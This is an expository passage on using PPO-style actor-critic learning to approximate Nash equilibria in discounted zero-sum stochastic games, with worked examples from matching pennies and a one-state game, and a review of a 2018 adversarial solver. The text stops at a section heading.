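# Policy-gradient actor-critic methods for approximating Nash equilibria in discounted zero-sum stochastic games

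## Zero-sum stochastic games, equilibrium and actor-critic learning

A stochastic game, or Markov game, moves between states. In each state, the players choose actions simultaneously, and the state and these actions determine the rewards and the probability of each next state. In the two-player zero-sum version, player 2's reward is the negative of player 1's. Shapley (1953) introduced the model, which Solan and Vieille (2015) describe as the first general dynamic model of a game.

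Policy-gradient actor-critic methods come from reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn to act by trial and error. The actor is the policy, a rule that gives each action a probability in each state, and it is updated in small gradient steps. The critic is a learned estimate of future reward, which is used in those updates to measure which actions did better than expected. Researchers designed these methods for a single learner in an environment with fixed rules. When two learners play against each other, it is not obvious that they will reach a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player gains by changing policy alone. Shapley proved in 1953 that such a pair exists in discounted zero-sum stochastic games, but whether gradient steps find it is a separate and harder question.

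### The game and its value

Cen and Chi (2023), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control*, set the game up in what is now the usual way. There is a finite set of states, a finite set of actions for each player, a reward r(s, a, b) to player 1 when the players choose a and b in state s, and a probability P(s′ | s, a, b) of moving to s′. A discount factor γ, below 1, multiplies each later reward once more per step. A stationary policy depends on the current state only, with no memory of how play got there. If player 1 uses the stationary policy μ and player 2 uses ν, the value function of the pair is player 1's expected discounted return:

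V(s; μ, ν) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … , starting from s ]

Player 1 tries to raise V and player 2 tries to lower it. The pair (μ, ν) is a Nash equilibrium if, in every state, no other policy for player 1 raises V against ν and no other policy for player 2 lowers V against μ. A game can have several equilibria, but they all give the same V, called the game value, as Wang and Klabjan (2018) point out in *Competitive Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations*.

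In Shapley's own version, play ends after each step with at least some fixed probability, which keeps the expected total payoff finite without a discount factor (Kalogiannis, 2021, *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, lecture notes). The two versions are interchangeable here because a discount factor of 0.9 has the same effect on expected returns as a 10% chance that the game ends after each step.

### Shapley's operator

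Suppose the players already knew what each next state was worth. Then the choice in the current state would be an ordinary one-shot matrix game, with one row per action of player 1, one column per action of player 2, and entries equal to the immediate reward plus the discounted worth of wherever play goes next. Von Neumann's minimax theorem gives every matrix game a value, the expected amount that player 1 can secure by randomising and that player 2 can hold player 1 down to. Shapley's operator, T, takes any guess V at the worth of the states and replaces it, state by state, with the value of that matrix game:

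(TV)(s) = value of the matrix with entries r(s, a, b) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a, b) V(s′), summing over s′

The game value is the unique fixed point of T because T is a contraction. If two guesses at the value function differ by at most d in every state, the matrices built from them differ by at most γd in every entry, and the value of a matrix game changes by no more than the largest change in any entry. Each application of T therefore multiplies the largest difference between the guesses by at most γ, so repeated application converges to the game value from any starting guess.

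Sorin's *Discounted Stochastic Games* gives a short proof that this limit is the value of the game. Suppose player 1 plays, in every state, an optimal mix for that state's matrix at the fixed point. Then, whatever player 2 does, the expected reward now plus the discounted fixed-point value of the next state is at least the fixed-point value of the current one. When the inequality for step n is weighted by γⁿ and all steps are summed, the intermediate values cancel, so player 1's expected total return is at or above the fixed point. By the same argument, player 2 can keep that return at or below the fixed point, so both players have optimal stationary policies. The proof also bounds the effect of errors. If the mix in each state falls short of optimal by e, the whole policy falls short by at most e/(1−γ), which is 10e when γ is 0.9.

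(Anyone checking these results against the mathematical literature should know that Sorin, and Attia and Oliu-Barton (2018) in *Shapley-Snow kernels, multiparameter eigenvalue problems and stochastic games*, multiply all payoffs by 1−γ and parametrise the game by that quantity. Their values at γ = 0.9 are a tenth of the ones here. The contraction factor is the same.)

### A game with one state

Take a game with a single live state and γ = 0.9.

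| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | pays 2, game stops | pays 0, state repeats |
| **Bottom** | pays 0, state repeats | pays 1, game stops |

If v is the current guess at what the state is worth, the matrix game has 2 and 1 on one diagonal and 0.9v in the other two cells. When both players need to mix over both actions, the value of a matrix is its determinant divided by the sum of its cofactors, a formula of Shapley and Snow's that Attia and Oliu-Barton restate. Here that gives

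Tv = (2 − 0.81v²) / (3 − 1.8v)

Starting from v = 0, the successive values are 0.667, 0.911, 0.976 and 0.988, and the limit is 0.990. This limit is the smaller root of 0.99v² − 3v + 2 = 0, the quadratic obtained by setting Tv = v. The larger root, 2.04, is spurious because at that continuation value Top against Right is a stable pair of pure actions, so the mixing formula does not apply. The error shrinks much faster than the guaranteed factor of 0.9 per round because the discounted continuation value matters only when the state repeats, which happens only about 16% of the time near equilibrium.

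At the limit, player 1 plays Top with probability 0.089, and player 2 plays Left with the same probability. If player 1 always played Top, player 2 would always play Right, and if player 1 always played Bottom, player 2 would always play Left. Player 1 would receive nothing in either case, whereas mixing guarantees 0.990. Player 2 benefits less from mixing, since always playing Right limits its loss to 1, which is only slightly worse.

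Player 1 rarely plays Top, the row with the largest prize, because playing it occasionally is enough to make player 2 lose as much on average from Left as from Right. The right frequency depends on the value of a repeat. Players who valued a repeat at zero would choose their first action a third of the time, and a player 2 who did so would concede 1.667 to an opponent who always played Top. A bad estimate of future value therefore leads to a bad mix of actions now, and in an actor-critic method the critic makes that estimate.

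Applying T exactly requires knowing all the rewards and transition probabilities and solving a linear programme in every state. A popular alternative in single-agent problems is policy iteration, which repeatedly evaluates the current policy and uses that evaluation to improve it. Actor-critic learning approximates this process from samples. But the direct translation to games (solve each state's matrix game, evaluate the resulting pair of policies, repeat) can diverge, as Winnicki and Srikant (2023) recall in *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm For Reinforcement Learning In Zero-Sum Markov Games*. The single-agent convergence proof relies on every new policy being at least as good as the last. In a game, each step maximises for one player and minimises for the other, so the evaluation need not move in one direction.

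Winnicki and Srikant restore convergence by applying T several more times before each improvement step. Their sufficient condition requires 30 or more steps of lookahead at γ = 0.9, but a sufficient condition is little guide to how many steps a typical game needs. Their theorem assumes exact computation in a known, fully observed game. The failure it fixes is still a concern for learning methods, because noise and neural networks don't cause it.

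### Exploitability

A best response is a policy that earns the most possible against one fixed opponent policy. Exploitability measures how much best responses gain against a given pair (μ, ν), and it is zero exactly at equilibrium. In a zero-sum game the players' two gains add up to

max over μ′ of V(s; μ′, ν) − min over ν′ of V(s; μ, ν′)

since the value of the pair itself cancels. Ding (2026), in the Princeton thesis *Reinforcement Learning*, uses this sum, for games of fixed length from a given starting state. Other papers average over the two players, which halves every figure. Cen and Chi's definition of an approximate equilibrium is different again and caps each player's gain separately, in every state. A cap of 0.1 there allows a sum of up to 0.2. None of this is deep, but a factor of two is easily mistaken for progress when numbers from different papers sit side by side.

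The one-state game shows the arithmetic. If player 1 plays Top with probability p and player 2 plays Left with probability q, then

V = (2pq + (1−p)(1−q)) / (1 − 0.9(p(1−q) + (1−p)q))

When both players choose at random with p = q = 0.5, V is 1.364. If the other player keeps choosing at random, player 1 can raise V to 1.818 by always playing Top, and player 2 can lower it to 0.909 by always playing Right. Each player gains 0.455 by switching, so the exploitability of the random pair is 0.909 as a sum and 0.455 as an average.

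In small games a computer can find best responses exactly, because once one player's policy is fixed the other faces an ordinary single-agent decision problem. In large games nobody can solve that problem exactly, so researchers train an adversary instead. Ding, for example, freezes the learned policies and trains new opponents against them in five two-player Atari games and a volleyball game, using the deep Q-network (DQN), a standard single-agent algorithm. The adversary's gain is a lower bound on exploitability, because no adversary can earn more in expectation than a best response. If training in the one-state game stopped with an adversary that played Top 80% of the time against the random player 2, the measured gain would be 0.273, while a best response would gain 0.455.

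A small measured gain can mean that the policy is strong or that the adversary is weak. This problem is worse when comparing algorithms. One algorithm may produce policies that are harder to learn against without being closer to equilibrium, and the same adversary with the same training budget will then understate their exploitability more. A large measured gain is much safer evidence because, apart from sampling noise in the estimated returns, it proves that the policy is exploitable by at least that much.

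### Policy gradients, critics and PPO

Consider first a single learner whose policy π depends on adjustable parameters θ, typically the weights of a neural network. Let Q(s, a) be the expected discounted return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards, and V(s) the average of Q over the policy's own actions. The advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. The policy gradient, in the form Cen and Chi give, is

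∇V(θ) = 1/(1−γ) · E[ ∇ log π(a | s) · A(s, a) ]

where the expectation runs over the states that the policy visits, with later visits discounted, and the actions that it takes there. A step in this direction makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less so. The formula would hold with Q in place of A. Subtracting V(s) leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because V(s) does not depend on the action, and Ding notes that it reduces the variance of estimates from samples. This matters a good deal in practice, where all the learner has is a batch of noisy episodes.

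Policy-gradient methods have modest guarantees even for one learner with exact gradients. Cen and Chi report that the basic method, with a table of softmax action probabilities, converges to an optimal policy but on some decision problems takes longer than exponential time to get close to one.

The critic is what makes advantages estimable. It is a second learned function, V̂, fitted to predict returns. After each step one can compare what the critic predicted with what happened next:

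δₜ = rₜ + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)

In the one-state game with both players acting at random and a perfect critic, Top against Left gives δ = 2 − 1.364 = 0.636, and Top against Right gives δ = 0.9 × 1.364 − 1.364 = −0.136. When player 1 plays Top, these two outcomes are equally likely, so Top's advantage is their average, 0.25.

Real critics are imperfect, and a single δ inherits their errors. Generalised advantage estimation, which John Schulman and colleagues proposed in 2015, adds up later errors with shrinking weights:

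Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, controls the trade-off between bias and variance. At λ = 0, the estimate uses one real reward and the critic's prediction of all later rewards, so it has low variance but inherits any bias in the critic. At λ = 1, the critic's later predictions cancel, leaving the return from step t to the end of the episode minus V̂(sₜ). This removes the bias but adds the randomness of every later step. Practitioners usually choose a value close to 1, such as 0.95.

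Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman and another group of colleagues introduced in 2017, is an actor-critic method built to get several gradient steps out of each batch of data. A frozen copy of the policy, π_old, collects the batch. The actor then maximises

L(θ) = E[ min( ρₜÂₜ , clip(ρₜ, 1−ε, 1+ε) Âₜ ) ], with ρₜ = π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ)

The ratio ρ corrects for the data having come from a slightly older policy, π_old. On the first gradient step, ρ equals 1 everywhere and the gradient of L is the ordinary sampled policy gradient. With further steps, the policy drifts from π_old, and the advantages, which were estimated for π_old, become less reliable. The clip discourages further drift by removing an action's contribution to the gradient once its probability has changed enough in the direction its advantage favors. With the common choice ε = 0.2, an action that had probability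 0.5 under π_old stops contributing above 0.6 if its advantage is positive, and below 0.4 if its advantage is negative.

Taking the minimum makes the rule one-sided. When other samples in the batch have lowered a good action's probability or raised a bad one's, the gradient remains nonzero and can reverse the change. Implementations also add a squared-error loss to train the critic, and often a small bonus for randomness in the policy to keep the actor from settling on one action before it has tried the others.

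The clip removes the incentive to move a probability further once the ratio has left the band, but it does not keep the ratio inside the band. All states share the same network weights, so an update for one sample also changes the probabilities in other states. In single-agent learning, the clip keeps each round of updates near the policy that produced the data, with little computation.

### An opponent that learns

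The formalism changes little with two players. Each player treats the other as part of the environment and has its own advantage function, which averages over the opponent's actions. Wang and Klabjan state that a pair of policies is a Nash equilibrium exactly when, in every state, no action of either player has a positive advantage and every action in use has an advantage of zero. This is encouraging because neither actor has reason to change its policy at an equilibrium.

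The equilibrium is hard to reach when both players are learning. If player 2's policy stays fixed, player 1 faces an ordinary decision problem whose rewards and transitions are averages over player 2's actions, and everything said above about single-agent learning applies. Once player 2 learns too, those averages change with every update to its policy. In the one-state game above, when both players act at random, Top has an advantage of +0.25 and player 1's gradient points towards Top, while player 2's points towards Right. If player 2 learns quickly and soon plays Left only 5% of the time, while player 1's policy has not changed, the value of the state falls from 1.364 to 0.955 and Top's advantage falls to −0.04. Data collected before the change would then push player 1 towards the wrong action, and a critic trained on them would overstate the value of the state by more than 40%.

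This is why the problem is called non-stationary. PPO's clip does not address it directly, because it limits how far a policy moves from its own older copy and does not account for how far the opponent has moved in the meantime. Even with exact values instead of noisy estimates, gradient play can circle an equilibrium indefinitely, as Cen and Chi illustrate with rock-paper-scissors. In a matrix game, the payoff is linear in each player's probabilities, and much of the theory relies on this. States complicate the problem because the formula for V(p, q) above also has both players' probabilities in the denominator. Convergence theorems for stochastic games exist, but they apply to modified updates, with unequal learning rates or a slowly changing critic.

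### Three uses of a copied network

Many of the proposed remedies keep an older copy of a network, but the terms "target network" and "old policy" can refer to different things. PPO's π_old is a behaviour snapshot that collects the data, supplies the denominator of the ratio ρ, and is replaced by a fresh copy after every batch. It affects the size of a step but doesn't change which pairs of policies are equilibria of the game.

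A target critic is a copy of the value function used to compute the critic's learning targets. The critic learns by moving V̂(s) towards r + γV̂(s′), and if both sides use the same weights, each update also shifts the target. DQN therefore computes the target from a slowly updated copy, which, as Ding notes, helps to stabilise training. Standard PPO has no separate target critic, but implementations commonly compute the critic's targets once per batch and hold them fixed for the gradient steps that follow, which has a similar effect over a much shorter span. In a stochastic game, the critic's values also determine the payoffs of the matrix game that the two actors play in each state, so slowing the critic gives the actors longer to settle one version of that game before it changes.

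The third use of the copy is as a reference policy, or magnet. The actor's objective includes a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions) from the trained policy to the reference. Unlike the other two uses, this changes the game. When both players are penalized for deviating from a fixed reference, they generally settle on policies that are not an equilibrium of the original game. They can reach the original equilibrium only if the penalty fades or the reference moves.

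How often the copy changes therefore matters as much as its role in the algorithm. A reference that updates after every batch is almost the same as a behaviour snapshot with a soft penalty instead of the clip, while one that stays fixed for thousands of batches defines a new problem for the players to solve. Any of these copies can also follow the live network continuously, as an exponential moving average (EMA) of its weights. Averaging weights is not the same as averaging policies, because a neural network's action probabilities are not linear in its weights, so results about the average policy of a run do not carry over to the EMA.

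## Matching pennies: why policy gradients circle and what clipping changes

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose heads or tails with equal probability. As a stochastic game, it has one state and ends after one round, so there is no future reward to estimate, and any failure to converge comes from the two learners alone. If the state repeated forever with γ = 0.9, all payoffs and gradients would be ten times larger, which would affect learning like a tenfold increase in step size.

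### The outward spiral

Let p and q be the two players' chances of heads, and write x = 2p − 1 and y = 2q − 1. Each runs from −1 (always tails) to 1 (always heads), with 0 at even odds. Player 1's expected payoff is then simply xy. Player 1 raises it by moving x in the direction of y, and player 2 lowers it by moving y against x. If both take a gradient step of size η at the same time,

x′ = x + ηy
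y′ = y − ηx

Squaring and adding, the cross terms cancel:

x′² + y′² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

Every step therefore multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 1 + η². At η = 0.1, the distance grows by a factor of about 1.64 in 100 steps. The point (x, y) circles the equilibrium about once every 63 steps and ends each lap about 37% further out. If play starts at p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, one player is showing the same side every time after about 330 steps.

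No choice of η helps, because the joint step (y, −x) is always at right angles to the line from the equilibrium, and a straight step along the tangent of a circle lands outside it. Smaller steps follow the circle more closely, but even a schedule of shrinking steps never brings the players closer to the equilibrium. Taking turns helps a little. If player 2 responds to player 1's new policy instead of the old one, the quantity x² + ηxy + y² stays constant, so the players circle without spiralling out.

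### A pull towards even odds

Now penalise each player for leaving even odds, by τx²/2 for player 1 and τy²/2 for player 2. The steps become

x′ = (1 − ητ)x + ηy
y′ = (1 − ητ)y − ηx

and the squared distance changes by the factor (1 − ητ)² + η². This is below 1 only if

η < 2τ / (1 + τ²)

| Step size η | Pull τ | Distance after 100 steps, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 1.64 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.49 |
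| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.61 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 4.58 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.995 |

For small η and τ, the pull shrinks the squared distance by about 2ητ per step and the rotation enlarges it by η², so the distance shrinks only when η is below about 2τ. Step size and regularisation therefore have to be set together, since the same τ = 0.1 that brings the players together at η = 0.1 fails badly at η = 0.3. Weak pulls are also slow. Even with the best step for a given τ, which is τ/(1 + τ²), halving the distance takes 139 steps at τ = 0.1 and nearly 14,000 at τ = 0.01.

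This condition does not apply to a single learner. Cen and Chi cover the natural policy gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes the policy rather than the parameters. With a table of softmax probabilities, it multiplies each action's probability by the exponential of η times the action's value and then renormalises. With an entropy bonus of strength τ and exact gradients, it converges for a single learner at any step size up to (1 − γ)/τ. For a one-shot problem at τ = 0.1, that allows steps of up to 10. In matching pennies, the same update reduces to the damped steps above near even odds, and the step-size limit is only 0.198. Weakening the bonus raises the limit for one learner but lowers it for two.

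The entropy bonus in most PPO implementations resembles the quadratic pull because a coin's entropy is

H = ln 2 − x²/2 − x⁴/12 − …

Near even odds, a bonus of τH is the quadratic penalty with the same τ, plus a constant. Further out it is stronger.

Matching pennies makes the entropy bonus look better than it is, because the policy the bonus favours happens to be the equilibrium. In the one-state game of the previous section, both players should choose their first action with probability 0.089, and the bonus moves them away from this equilibrium. If the value of a repeat is held at its equilibrium level of 0.990 and both players receive an entropy bonus of 0.1, the balance point moves to 0.352 for player 1's Top and 0.039 for player 2's Left. Player 2 ends up further from even odds than before, even though the bonus rewards randomising, because Right is the better reply to an opponent who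 plays Top so often. The effect on payoffs is smaller than the change in the policies suggests. Player 1's policy now guarantees 0.948 instead of 0.990, and the players' summed exploitability is about 0.05.

With sampled gradients, the same entropy bonus can be too weak for one small game and too strong for another. *NashDreamer* (2026), which is mainly about learning a model of a game, tests REINFORCE, the basic sampled policy gradient, in rock-paper-scissors without a neural network. The players started exactly at equilibrium. They drifted away with an entropy bonus of 0.0003, typical of single-agent work, and a bonus of 0.2 only slowed the drift. In a three-card version of the bidding game Goofspiel, whose equilibrium is deterministic, the bonus of 0.2 kept REINFORCE from settling on the equilibrium. The test varied the bonus and the starting point, so it leaves open whether smaller steps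 would have kept the players in place. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) point out that magnetic mirror descent, a policy-gradient method with a built-in pull towards a reference policy, works at entropy levels above those usual for single-agent problems.

*Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) provides some evidence from a discounted, two-state version of matching pennies. Matching pays player 1 in state A and player 2 in state B, and the state switches whenever player 1 shows heads. With exploration and γ = 0.95, the policies oscillated less and less from all ten sampled starting points and settled at the equilibrium. That equilibrium is again even odds, so this game cannot show whether the pull toward even odds introduces bias.

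### Cycling and divergence beyond matching pennies

Cen and Chi note that the natural policy gradient without a bonus is the same rule as multiplicative weights, an older method from online learning. Theorems about multiplicative weights therefore apply directly to this policy-gradient method, at least in matrix games with exact payoffs.

*Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization* (Cheung and Piliouras, 2019) describes an earlier result that Bailey and Piliouras, and independently Cheung, had proved. If a zero-sum game has an equilibrium in which both players use every action, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between that equilibrium and the current policies rises at every step. The policies end up near the boundary, where some action has almost no probability.

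Their own theorem concerns the predictability of play from a small region of starting points, each described by the total payoff that each action has accumulated so far. As long as every action keeps at least some fixed probability and the step size ε is small enough, the region's volume grows exponentially as play proceeds, by a factor of 1 plus a term proportional to ε² per step. In matching pennies at even odds, the factor is exactly 1 + ε², the same as in the spiral. Two runs that start almost identically can therefore double their distance apart in on the order of 1/ε² steps. The only exceptions are trivial games, in which each player has an action that is best whatever the opponent does.

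The volume argument also proves that some runs must reach the boundary. One step changes each accumulated payoff by a limited amount, so the space that a run can have reached grows only polynomially with time, and an exponentially growing region cannot stay inside it forever. Every small region therefore contains at least one starting point from which some action's probability eventually falls below the fixed level. This still happens if the two players use different step sizes, or if step sizes shrink like 1/√t, a standard choice in online learning.

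*Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) proves that, under this rule, the players' policies converge to the boundary in every non-trivial two-player zero-sum game, even when the players update from sampled actions. If the equilibrium uses every action, then once the policies leave any closed region away from the boundary, their expected time to return to it is infinite.

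### Why the average converges

The same spiral has a well-behaved average. Each step moves x by ηy, so the total movement of x over T steps is η times the sum of the y values, and the average of y is

(x_T − x₀) / (ηT)

Because x stays between −1 and 1, this average shrinks towards zero as T grows. The players spend as much of each lap on one side of the equilibrium as on the other. In the run from p = 0.6 and q = 0.5 at η = 0.1, they are more than four times as far from equilibrium after 300 steps as at the start, but their average policies are within 0.02 of 0.5.

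For other matrix games, and for runs that hit the boundary, the argument uses regret, which is how much more a player would have earned with the best fixed policy in hindsight. If exploitability is defined as the sum of the two players' gains from best responding, the exploitability of the average pair equals the sum of their average regrets, because payoffs are linear in each player's probabilities. So if both players' average regrets vanish, their average policies converge to equilibrium, even if their latest policies do not. With a fixed step size η, the bound on exploitability levels off at an amount proportional to η, and shrinking the steps over time removes this remainder.

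Experiments with several update rules show the same pattern. *Actor-Critic Policy Optimization in Partially Observable Multiagent Environments* (2018) plotted the dynamics of policy-gradient variants in matching pennies and other small games, and the average policies converged in every game tried. *Combining No-regret and Q-learning* (2019) reports that the last iterate of regret matching, which plays actions in proportion to past regret, diverges in rock-paper-scissors and matching pennies, while the average converges. In *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (2020), mirror descent orbits the equilibrium in matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and a skewed version of matching pennies with its equilibrium at 3/5 and 2/5, so the cycling does not depend on the symmetry of the game.

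The guarantee for average play in matrix games is little help when training neural networks. A run ends with the last policy, and averaging network weights does not average the policies. Rudolph and colleagues describe one correct way to play the average, which is to pick a past policy at random at the start of each game and use it until the end. This requires storing every past policy or training another network to imitate the mixture. The guarantee also does not cover games with several states, where the players would need low regret over whole policies against a changing opponent.

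### What the clip does to the spiral

Suppose both players now use PPO with ε = 0.2, and player 2 shows heads more than half the time. Heads then has a positive advantage for player 1. If the behaviour snapshot has p = 0.5, samples of heads stop pushing p upward at 0.6, as in the earlier example. Samples of tails stop pushing p upward at the same point, because the probability of tails has then fallen to 0.8 times its old value. The clip limits how far player 1 moves in one batch, but player 1 still moves in the ordinary policy-gradient direction, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) notes, and that direction carries the players round the equilibrium.

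When the steps are small enough that no ratio leaves the band, PPO in this game is plain gradient play and inherits the factor 1 + η². The opposite extreme is easy to work out by hand. Let each player have exact advantages and keep improving the clipped objective on each batch until nothing more can be gained. A player who wants more heads then moves from p to 1.2p if p is at least 0.5, and to 0.2 + 0.8p otherwise, with a ceiling of 1. The rule for tails is the mirror image. Starting very close to equilibrium, at p = q = 0.51:

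| Batch | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1, chance of heads | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| Player 2, chance of heads | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.00 |

After twelve batches, player 2 never shows heads. From p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, the players instead move in a loop, and after batch 9 they are within 0.004 of where they were after batch 1. They don't approach the equilibrium in either case, because the size of each move depends on the clip width and the sign of the advantage, and no longer on the advantage's magnitude. In practice, PPO takes a limited number of gradient steps per batch, and its behavior falls somewhere between these extremes.

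The policy can also cross the edge of the band, because clipping only "removes the incentive" to do so, as *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), the original PPO paper, puts it. In matching pennies, a gradient step taken at p = 0.59 can land at 0.65, where the objective is flat, so nothing brings p back before the next batch. Above p = 0.833, the upper edge of the band exceeds 1, so samples of heads with a positive advantage can push player 1 to a deterministic policy.

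Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, measured how far probability ratios move outside the clipping range when neural-network policies are trained on single-agent benchmarks. With ε = 0.2, which sets a nominal ceiling of 1.2, ratios exceeded 4 on almost all tasks. They attribute this partly to other samples in the batch, which can push a clipped sample's ratio further out of range. They prove that a small enough step will do so whenever the gradient of the whole batch aligns with the clipped sample's own unclipped gradient. Across a million samples, this condition held for 25% to 45%, depending on the task. They also show that, with three or more actions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new policies can be infinite even when the sampled action's ratio stays within the range, because the probability of another action can fall to zero.

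Implementations also commonly shift and rescale the advantages in each batch to zero mean and unit variance. The PPO set-up in *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (2026), for instance, does this over batches of 512 plays and then makes four passes over each batch. If the advantage estimates are accurate, rescaling removes the slowing near equilibrium. At p = 0.5, the true advantages of heads and tails for player 1 are y and −y, and they become +1 and −1 whether player 2 shows heads 90% of the time or 50.1%.

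If the estimates are raw payoffs, each is already close to +1 or −1, so rescaling changes little, but the noise stays large. With 512 plays, the noise in the estimated difference between heads and tails is as large as the difference once q is within about 0.02 of 0.5. Fan and Farina (2026) argue more generally in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* that a single agent's policy randomness is mostly exploration and fades with training, whereas players at a mixed equilibrium must keep randomising, so the noise in the advantages persists.

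### Evidence on clipping with two learners

There is little theory about clipping itself in games. For a single learner, *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (2026) treats PPO as approximate gradient ascent and bounds how far the clipped gradient drifts from its initial value during the passes over a batch. This kind of argument doesn't carry over to a zero-sum game, because exact gradient steps by both players produce the spiral. Fan and Farina state that PPO has no general convergence theorem with nonlinear function approximation.

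*Coupling-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Co-Evolving Graph Games* (Kim, Lan and Montreuil, 2026) comes closest to a direct analysis with two learners. Its two agents expand linked networks, such as hydrogen filling stations and the plants that supply them. The paper proves a uniform bound on how far the policies can drift under an idealised update with a Kullback–Leibler penalty on each policy change. The clipped update has no such bound on iterations when the clip is inactive. In experiments on a 300-node road network, the penalised method found a productive plan in 90% of runs and the PPO version in 30%, though the shared hyperparameters may have suited one method better. Both agents benefit when the technology is adopted, so the game lacks the opposition that drives the cycling, and the theorem concerns stability rather than equilibrium.

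*Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) trained a protagonist and an adversary together with PPO in Lava World, a small zero-sum grid game. At equilibrium the adversary must randomise widely over hidden goals. Self-play failed to converge, and the policies cycled and were nearly deterministic for most of training, which is broadly consistent with the matching-pennies calculation. This result comes from one game, and a better-tuned entropy bonus might have changed it.

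Fan and Farina's measurements are more informative about the clip width. They trained independent PPO, in which each player learns separately, on three finite games with hidden information. A win scores 1 and a loss −1. They computed exploitability exactly, as an average over the two players.

| Clip width ε | Abrupt Dark Hex | Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | Liar's Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.123 | 0.116 | 0.112 |
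| 0.05 | 0.122 | 0.116 | 0.108 |
| 0.1 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.116 |
| 0.2 | 0.209 | 0.152 | 0.138 |

The usual single-agent clip width of 0.2 was the worst of the four in every game, and widths below 0.05 brought no further gain. An exception was phasic policy gradient, a relative of PPO, which did best at the two widest settings in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe. The strength of the pull towards random play mattered about as much as the clip width. For independent PPO, a pull coefficient of 0.05 gave the lowest exploitability in all three games, between 0.102 and 0.110, and both 0.02 and 0.2 were clearly worse. Fan and Farina varied the clip width and the coefficient separately, so their results do not show whether a wider clip needs a stronger pull, as the condition on η and τ in matching pennies suggests.

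## A 2018 algorithm: PPO against a trained adversary in a pursuit game

In matching pennies, two players who learn at the same speed circle the equilibrium. If one learns much faster, the slower player always faces something close to a best response, and its strategy circles closer to the equilibrium. Wang and Klabjan built a deep-learning equilibrium solver on this idea in 2018, as part of a method for inferring a game's reward function from demonstrations by imperfect players. The method guesses a reward function, compares the demonstrations with equilibrium play under that guess, adjusts the guess and repeats, so it needs a new equilibrium after each adjustment. The solver combines PPO's clipped updates, a separate value network for each player and periodically refreshed copies of the networks.

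### Why the adversary learns faster

In matching pennies, player 1 raises the payoff xy and player 2 lowers it. If player 2 always best-responded, y would be −1 (always tails) whenever x was positive and 1 (always heads) whenever x was negative. Player 1's gradient step would become

x′ = x − η · sign(x)

Player 1 would then walk straight to even odds and stay within one step of them.

A trained adversary takes time to respond. If player 2's step size is k times player 1's and both are small, the players settle into a loop in which x swings between −1/√k and 1/√k. A faster adversary therefore makes player 1's swings smaller but doesn't eliminate them. At k = 1, x covers its whole range. At k = 30, player 1's chance of heads stays between 0.41 and 0.59, and a best response wins at most 0.18 per round.

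Player 2 still swings between always playing heads and always playing tails, so its final policy is useless as an equilibrium policy. Wang and Klabjan therefore keep only the slower player's policy and find the other player's in a separate run with the roles exchanged.

### One iteration of training

Call the policy that the run is meant to find f, and the adversary g. Each iteration goes as follows.

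1. Frozen copies of f and g play each other from 64 random starting states for 10 steps each, which gives 640 transitions.
2. Each player has its own value network, which predicts that player's return. Generalised advantage estimation with λ = 0.9 combines these predictions with the rewards.
3. One player takes a gradient step on its own clipped loss. In about 90 of every 100 iterations this is g, with a learning rate of 3·10⁻⁴. In the others it is f, with a learning rate of 10⁻⁴.
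4. The value networks learn by squared error, and the target for each state is the network's own prediction plus the estimated advantage.
5. After every tenth iteration, the frozen copies take on the current weights.

Wang and Klabjan call the frozen copies target networks, but the policy copies are snapshots of the behaviour policies. The solver also stores copies of the value networks, but the formulas for the critics' learning targets use the current weights, so it has no target critic in the usual sense. The second value network is redundant in principle because one player's value function in a zero-sum game is the negative of the other's.

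Standard PPO makes several passes over one batch. This solver plays new games at every iteration and keeps the same frozen policies for ten iterations. Those ten iterations amount to a single PPO batch of 6,400 transitions, split into ten parts, each used once. In a cycle of 100 iterations, all of f's updates fall between two refreshes of the frozen policies. This removes most of the non-stationarity, because f completes one round of PPO against a nearly constant adversary and then stays fixed while the adversary completes about nine.

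The paper's pseudocode reverses the refresh. It copies the frozen weights onto the trained networks, which would undo the training every ten iterations, so a reimplementation should follow the paper's text instead. The printed clipped loss also omits the probability ratio from its clipped terms. With that loss, the gradient would be zero right after a refresh and neither policy would ever move, so Wang and Klabjan presumably used the standard PPO loss. They do not give the clip width.

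### How old the snapshot should be

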